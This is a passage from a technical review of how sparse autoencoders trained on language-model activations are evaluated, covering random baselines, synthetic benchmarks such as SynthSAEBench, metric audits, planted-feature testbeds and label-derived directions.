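An experimenter might take the generator's settings only from SAEs that score well on standard evaluations. Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative these scores are by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some components kept at or near random values. In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and decoder are trained. In the Soft-Frozen version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

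They report that these baselines nearly match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability measures how well a language model predicts when a latent fires from a written description of that latent. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents classify text, and causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity without altering others. The table gives their BatchTopK results at layer 12 with an L0 of 160.

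| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches full training on every measure. In the headline comparison, the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

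The Soft-Frozen baseline also learns a lot about the activations, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe the baseline's adjustments as vanishingly small, but they raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.79, most of the way to the fully trained level.

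A completely random SAE does much worse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an SAE with random weights and a matched L0 scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.79 on interpretability and 0.29 against 0.70 on causal editing. Standard scores can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they distinguish poorly between partly random and fully trained SAEs, so a good score doesn't establish that an SAE's directions and frequencies are suitable to copy into a generator.

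Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. Interpretability scores were similar for the larger trained models and their randomised copies. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

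A random transformer still contains some real structure. Multiplying a sum of features by a weight matrix changes the features' directions but keeps their coefficients, so sparse structure in the token embeddings can survive random layers. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make data look sparser. In the randomised models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

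This matters for calibration because a latent that fires on only one token is exactly as frequent as that token. Token frequencies roughly follow a Zipf law, so the latent frequencies of an SAE trained on a random model could also follow a power law. The power laws measured on real SAEs therefore don't show by themselves how often a model's learned features fire. Fitting the same curve to a randomised copy of the model would be a useful control.

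### Anchors that need no SAE

Some measurements avoid this circularity. Word frequencies come from the text alone, though a model may not have one feature per word. The length and covariance of activations come directly from the model, but many different generators can match them. In SynthSAEBench, 34 active features with strengths around 4.5 give about the right average length, but 136 features at half that strength would give the same length.

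Matching the covariance is more demanding, but it still leaves most of the generator undetermined. In 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix contains 295,296 separate numbers, while the directions of 16,384 features have about 12.6 million degrees of freedom. A Gaussian distribution with no sparse features can match the mean and covariance exactly.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to measure the number of active features in a way that would expose such a Gaussian. They decomposed activations by sparse coding and tested four measures of sparsity on synthetic data with a known answer. One of the two that worked was

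average coefficient norm = average sum of coefficients / average largest coefficient.

If every active feature has the same strength, the first measure equals the number of active features. The other, normalised loss, adds a penalty for whatever the decomposition leaves out. Both gave roughly the right number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also separated three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse sums of features. Counting nonzero coefficients overestimated the number of active features.

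On token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, normalised loss was far below its value for a Gaussian. BERT's later layers also appeared sparse, with the first and last layers the sparsest. This evidence for sparse structure does not depend on an SAE's training settings, but it still relies on a learned dictionary.

It is less useful for setting a generator's L0. The levelling-off point of 20 is below SynthSAEBench's 34 active features. Unequal strengths also lower the estimate, so four features with strengths 5, 5, 1 and 1 count as only 12/5 = 2.4. In superposition, features are supposed to greatly outnumber dimensions, and Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may fail in that case because the data start to look Gaussian.

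### Testing synthetic activations on the model

Another way to break the circle is to let the model's response decide whether synthetic activations are realistic. Giglemiani and colleagues borrowed heavily from an SAE but tested the result on GPT-2 Small. For their most careful version, they began with a real layer-1 activation and built a synthetic one as follows:

1. Find the active latents and the strength of each.
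2. Replace the strongest latent with one that fires about as often and has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with it, the average similarity between two real activations.
3. Replace every other latent with one whose similarity to the new strongest latent matches the original similarity.
4. Keep the original strengths and decode the result.

Their test, described earlier, records when the final layer changes fastest as a real activation moves towards a target. The table compares the resulting distributions with those for real targets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so zero means they are identical.

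| Target | Distance from the result for real targets |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 0.45 |
| Latents matched for frequency and strength | 0.28 |
| Latents also matched for similarity | 0.11 |

A generator that matched only the covariance of real activations, or only the frequencies and strengths of SAE latents, would therefore fail this test.

The most careful version of the synthetic activations failed a second test. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed a real activation in a random direction, the final layer hardly changed at first, as if the model were correcting small errors. This stability was less pronounced around every kind of synthetic activation. SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference, so the synthetic activations probably still combined latents in the wrong way.

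These tests cover only one early layer and evaluate one vector at a time. A generator could pass them with badly wrong feature frequencies, as long as each sample was plausible.

### Planting the statistics and retraining

An experimenter could also give the synthetic features the statistics measured from a trained SAE, train a second SAE on the synthetic data with the same settings, and compare the two SAEs' statistics. If the planted features had a Zipf exponent of 1.0 and the second SAE's latents had 1.2, training would have steepened the curve, and the exponent measured from the first SAE would probably be too high as well. The experimenter could then adjust the generator until an SAE trained on its output had the same statistics as the one trained on the real model.

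A more convincing test would fit the generator to an SAE with one width and L0, then use it to predict what SAEs with other settings will learn from the real model. A generator that only copied the first SAE's quirks would probably fail this test, because rates of absorption and co-firing change with these settings.

Even a perfect match would not show that the planted features are the right ones. In the animal example, both answer keys produce identical samples, so any given SAE would learn the same thing from either. Only evidence from outside the samples, such as how the model uses the two directions, could favour one over the other.

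### Does SynthSAEBench behave like a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a looser version of this matching test. They argue that results on their benchmark transfer to language models because it reproduces five known patterns: Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents, supervised probes detect features better than latents do, raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

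Such a match is evidence for the generator only if other plausible generators would not match, and some of these patterns seem easy to reproduce. Letting more latents fire will usually raise recall and lower precision. Probes trained on the right answers should beat latents trained without them in almost any difficult setting. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also perform about equally on Korznikov and colleagues' own data, which have no hierarchy or correlations. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned JumpReLU for their synthetic data, which may have helped it keep up with BatchTopK.)

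The patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more distinctive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that these patterns persisted when they changed the correlations, firing probabilities, strengths and depth of the trees. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, because it doesn't depend on one exact setting, but it also means the patterns can't show which setting is right. The researchers suggest building generators on rival theories of how models represent concepts and comparing how SAEs train on each. That would be a better test, because some of the generators might fail it.

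They acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions, that the benchmark simplifies correlations and trees, and that there may be "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on language models.

Their main defence is the lower-bound argument, that an SAE which fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that features would only be harder to recover from a more realistic version of their data. But added realism does not always make recovery harder. Unequal frequencies improved BatchTopK's recovery on Korznikov and colleagues' data, and a wider spread of strengths improved the matched cosine in SynthSAEBench.

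The benchmark is also harder than large language models in at least one respect, because its features are more crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even with ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions, a direction's similarity to its nearest neighbor would typically be below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark because of crowding that a large model doesn't have, in which case the lower bound would not hold.

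### An audit that relies on the generator

David Chanin, one of SynthSAEBench's creators, then used it to test the metrics researchers apply to real SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines whether six evaluations from SAEBench give consistent scores when repeated on one SAE, whether the scores improve during training and separate different SAEs, and whether they track how well SAEs recover the true features in SynthSAEBench.

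For the synthetic part, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five architectures at seven levels of L0. Three damaged SAEs and a perfect one, built from the planted directions and coefficients, served as controls. Chanin recreated three evaluations with planted features in place of human concepts:

- Sparse probing, with 92 tasks such as detecting whether a given feature is active.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents most important for one class and measures whether the probe for that class suffers more than the others. It used 60 groups of four sibling features.
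- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which trains a probe on data where two attributes always occur together, then removes latents linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. It used 9 to 12 pairs of features.

Across the trained SAEs, sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with the matched cosine. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of ten removed latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 with 500 removed latents, and it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, but even it separated variants of one architecture poorly.

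Chanin repeated the synthetic part on three modified versions of the benchmark to see whether the conclusions depended on the generator. The table gives rank correlations with the matched cosine, excluding the controls.

| Generator | Trained SAEs | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, ten latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as spread out | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
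| Firing probabilities halved | 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Firing probabilities raised by half | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

With only five SAEs, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither SCR's swing from 0.90 to −0.10 nor sparse probing's equally large swing from 0.00 to 1.00 means much. Chanin treats SCR's swing as a sign that it is unreliable, but attributes sparse probing's zero to an irregular relationship between L0 and the matched cosine.

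TPP's result seems to depend more on the generator. With the controls included, its correlation is 0.18 on the standard version and between 0.65 and 0.77 on the three modified versions. Part of the increase may come from the controls, which make up four of the nine SAEs in each modified version but only four of 39 in the standard one. Even so, someone starting from a modified version might have judged TPP much more favourably.

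The evidence from Gemma-2-2b does not depend on the generator, so it is a good reason to distrust both TPP and SCR whether or not SynthSAEBench is realistic. With 500 latents removed, both scores got worse as SAEs trained. With ten removed, SCR still got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs. TPP improved, but its scores varied by 39% of their average between repeated runs on the same SAE.

It also weakens part of the argument for the benchmark's realism. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Matryoshka's good results on SAEBench as one of the patterns their generator reproduces, and SAEBench includes TPP and SCR. If those two metrics are unreliable, only Matryoshka's results on the other metrics can support this claim.

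## Known directions planted in real activations

A synthetic generator can be wrong about every part of an activation. A hybrid testbed takes nearly everything from a real model and adds one feature that the experimenter knows:

1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and save its activations x at one layer.
2. Choose a direction d of length one, a strength c, and a rule for which tokens receive the feature. The switch b is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere.
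3. Replace each activation with x + b·c·d.
4. Train an SAE on the edited activations in the usual way.
5. Find the latent whose decoder direction is closest to d, and check whether it fires on the chosen tokens.
6. Train a second SAE on the unedited activations from the same random start, to make sure that no such latent appears without the planted feature.

The background activations keep the model's own feature frequencies, co-firing, geometry, dense signals and noise, so experimenters don't have to guess them. But they have the ground truth for only one feature, the one they planted.

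### A worked detection example

Suppose activations have a typical length of 28, as at layer 10 of Pythia-160M, and the planted feature fires on one token in a thousand at strength 4. By the rule that multiplies firing probability by squared strength, it adds an average of 0.001 × 4² = 0.016 to the squared length. Its share of the total is

0.016/28² = 0.016/784 ≈ 0.00002,

or 0.002%. Even on the tokens where it fires, the share is only 2%. Explained variance would hardly change if the SAE missed the feature completely. As with the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, a hybrid test therefore has to score the direction and the firings, not just the reconstruction.

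Whether the SAE uses a latent for the planted feature depends on how much of the squared length that latent could account for if used for something else. Suppose 16,384 latents together account for 80% of the squared length, and their contributions fall in proportion to 1/rank, roughly as in real SAEs. The latent at rank r then accounts for about 7.8%/r, and the planted feature would rank about 3,800th. A dictionary of 16,384 latents should therefore include the feature, but one of 2,048 probably would not.

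| Strength | Share of total squared length | Approximate rank | Best F1 from a simple projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005% | 15,000 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.002% | 3,800 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.008% | 950 | above 0.99 |

The last column assumes a constant strength and the same background standard deviation as in the earlier threshold example, about 1 along d. At strength 4, even the best threshold misses about a third of the firings, and about a fifth of its detections are false.

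The feature also needs an active latent on the tokens where it fires. If 50 active latents share 80% of the squared length, they contribute about 12.5 each on average, so a latent for a feature that contributes 16 should usually be among them. With only 20 active latents, the average is 31, and the feature's latent could often be excluded because others are stronger.

### Changing a real direction and retraining

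Very few published studies, if any, seem to add a new direction to a language model's activations and then retrain an SAE. The closest experiment, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), weakened existing directions instead.

The researchers used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob got home, Bob gave the keys to". The right answer is the indirect object, Ann, and the repeated name, Bob, is the subject. They studied one attention head's query vectors, which determine what earlier tokens the head takes information from. These vectors contain information about both names.

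SAEs trained on these vectors often learned a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for nearly every one of the 216 possible indirect objects, but never for more than 22 subjects. This held for dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents and a wide range of L1 penalties. Both roles use the same list of names, so frequency is unlikely to explain the gap. But the indirect-object directions were slightly longer, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that they kept the SAEs from learning the subject directions.

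To test this, they subtracted a fraction α of the indirect object's direction from each activation and trained new SAEs with 1,024 latents. As α rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer indirect objects and more subjects. Because the edit weakened only one set of features, the result is good evidence that strong features can hide weaker ones.

Makelov and colleagues also built a purely synthetic version, adding two random vectors whose average lengths matched those of the two kinds of name. SAEs again found the longer vectors more easily when a latent needed an F1 of at least 0.9 to count, but the difference shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds. In the real activations, the difference was large even at a threshold of 0.5, so something besides length that was missing from the synthetic version must contribute to it.

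### Training a model to contain known parts

A second approach is to train a model so that its internal steps are known in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its activation on another input, and rewarded the network if its output changed as the algorithm's would. They also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output.

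The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights produced by Tracr, a tool that compiles programs directly into models. Gupta and colleagues note that their models could in principle test whether SAEs recover the values of the algorithm's steps. They did not try this, because each model performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. The method also fixes which component holds a value, but not which direction represents it. An SAE test would need models that perform many tasks at once and a way to find the directions.

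*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used SAEs on four Tracr models and perfectly identified each algorithm's attention components. This tested whether SAEs could help find components, not whether they could recover directions, and Tracr models have no superposition.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides known directions by using a model in which each MLP's output is a sparse sum of vectors stored in the weights, one for each active neuron. The researchers trained an SAE on these outputs and a transcoder to predict them from the MLP's inputs. The transcoder's average nearest cosine to the true vectors was 52.6% higher than the SAE's, and its final error was 3.8 times lower. The transcoder probably benefits from seeing the inputs, which determine which neurons fire. The model does build its MLP outputs from these vectors, but a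 single vector may not represent a concept that a person would recognise.

### Estimating directions from labels

The third approach leaves both the model and its activations unchanged, and uses labelled text to estimate directions that are already there. For the indirect object Ann, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations on all prompts with that answer and subtracted the overall average:

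u(Ann) = E[x | indirect object is Ann] − E[x].

They did the same for each subject and for the order of the names. Swapping one of these vectors for another in the model's activations had the intended effect on its prediction more than 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs that were trained only on IOI prompts and had random, frozen decoder directions.

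Better architectures narrowed the gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) found that TopK SAEs could almost match the label-derived directions. In a revised version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) also found TopK SAEs competitive when they removed one latent and added another. But these SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts and had exactly three active latents, which is the number of labelled attributes. An experimenter would not normally know how many active latents to use.

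*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) automated the search for places in a model where labelled attributes matter. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small, edits using directions derived from the labels succeeded more than 90% of the time. Changing 16 SAE latents hardly affected the prediction when the target was the subject or the order of the names. On a pattern-completion task in Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 latents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. Changing only two succeeded in 25% of cases with an SAE of about 65,000 latents, and in about 5% with an SAE of 16,000.

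These figures may understate what the SAEs had learned. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream to reconstruct the outputs of single attention heads, keeping the active latents whose directions were closest to that of the head's output. Some failures could come from this reconstruction step. The label-derived directions also had the advantage of 10,000 training prompts from the task itself.

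*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". Each of its 159 concepts pairs a word with its grammatical role, giving 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. Each latent's score is the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. The supervised SAEs in the table had an extra loss that tied each latent to one concept.

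| Model | TopK explained variance | TopK score | Supervised SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.98 | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.9% | 99.5% |

Explained variance is nearly the same in every row, while the TopK score varies by 25 percentage points. The first three models produce sentence embeddings and the last three generate text. The table does not show that SAEs work better on the text generators, because Zhang and McCoy chose the SAE settings for those models to maximise the TopK score on validation data, but chose the settings for the embedding models by sparsity and reconstruction.

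A latent can also score high while making many errors. Suppose a latent fires at one fixed strength on every sentence with its subject, and on 4.2% of the others. It would score 97.9%, but each subject appears in one sentence in 77, so only about a quarter of the latent's firings would be correct. The score is an average over latents, each paired with the concept it matches best, so a concept that no latent represents does not lower it.

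*AlignSAE* (2025) reports a worse result for six labelled relations. An ordinary SAE spread its activity for each relation over hundreds to thousands of latents, and the most active latent's share of that activity was near zero. This measure includes latents that fire regardless of the relation, so even an SAE with one perfect latent per relation could score badly.

### When the labels are wrong about the features

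A label-derived direction is only an estimate of a feature, and it can contain the same mistake as an SAE latent. Take the earlier hedging example, where feature 1 fires with probability p and both features have strength 1. The average over samples with feature 1, minus the overall average, is

(1 − p) × (d₁ + [P(2 | 1 on) − P(2 | 1 off)]·d₂).

Apart from the factor 1 − p, this is the formula for a latent that has absorbed part of a correlated feature. The hedged latent would therefore match the label-derived direction perfectly and count as a success. IOI avoids the problem because its attributes are independent by design. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend estimating all the directions together by linear regression, but this corrects only for labelled attributes.

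The labels may also divide the data differently from the best sparse description. On IOI, SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss than the best one with a latent for each cloud, at every L1 penalty they tried. More training data would not fix this, because splitting lowers the loss.

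### Making a hand-planted feature more realistic

Planting a direction by hand avoids these doubts about the answer key, but it has four weaknesses of its own.

The rest of the model never learned to use the planted direction. This does not affect SAE training, which depends only on the activations, but the test cannot show whether changing the latent would control the model. To test that, an experimenter could continue training the model with the feature planted, on a task where the right answer depends on whether the feature is on.

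A feature planted in randomly chosen tokens fires independently of everything else, which makes the test too easy because it rules out hedging and absorption. Tying the feature to a property of the text, such as being inside quotation marks, would make it co-fire with other features realistically and last for several tokens. But the model may already have a quotation feature, and if the two always fire together at fixed strengths, the SAE will probably merge them into one latent. Planting the feature in a random half of the quotations, at varying strengths, makes it useful for the SAE to represent them separately. It also tests for absorption, since the SAE's existing quotation latent might stop firing in that half.

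The edited activations may lie outside the region that real ones occupy. Adding d at strength 4 shifts an activation by four standard deviations if the background along d has a standard deviation of 1, but by 40 if it is 0.1, and even a poor SAE could detect a shift of 40. The experimenter should therefore measure the background along d before setting the strength. Taking d from the difference between two real activations would avoid directions in which activations hardly vary, and tests like those of Giglemiani and colleagues could check whether the model responds normally to the edited activations.

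Recovering one planted feature doesn't show whether the other latents are correct. Planting 200 features at once would help, and if each fires on one token in a thousand, they add an average of only 0.2 active features per token. An experimenter could vary their frequencies, strengths and overlaps to find when an SAE starts to miss them. The SAE might then miss real features with similar properties too. Makelov and colleagues are sceptical of this inference, because planted features, like toy models, may lack something important about real ones. Giving planted features realistic firing patterns and geometry would weaken that objection but not remove it, because the experimenter still assumes that a feature is a single direction with a strength.
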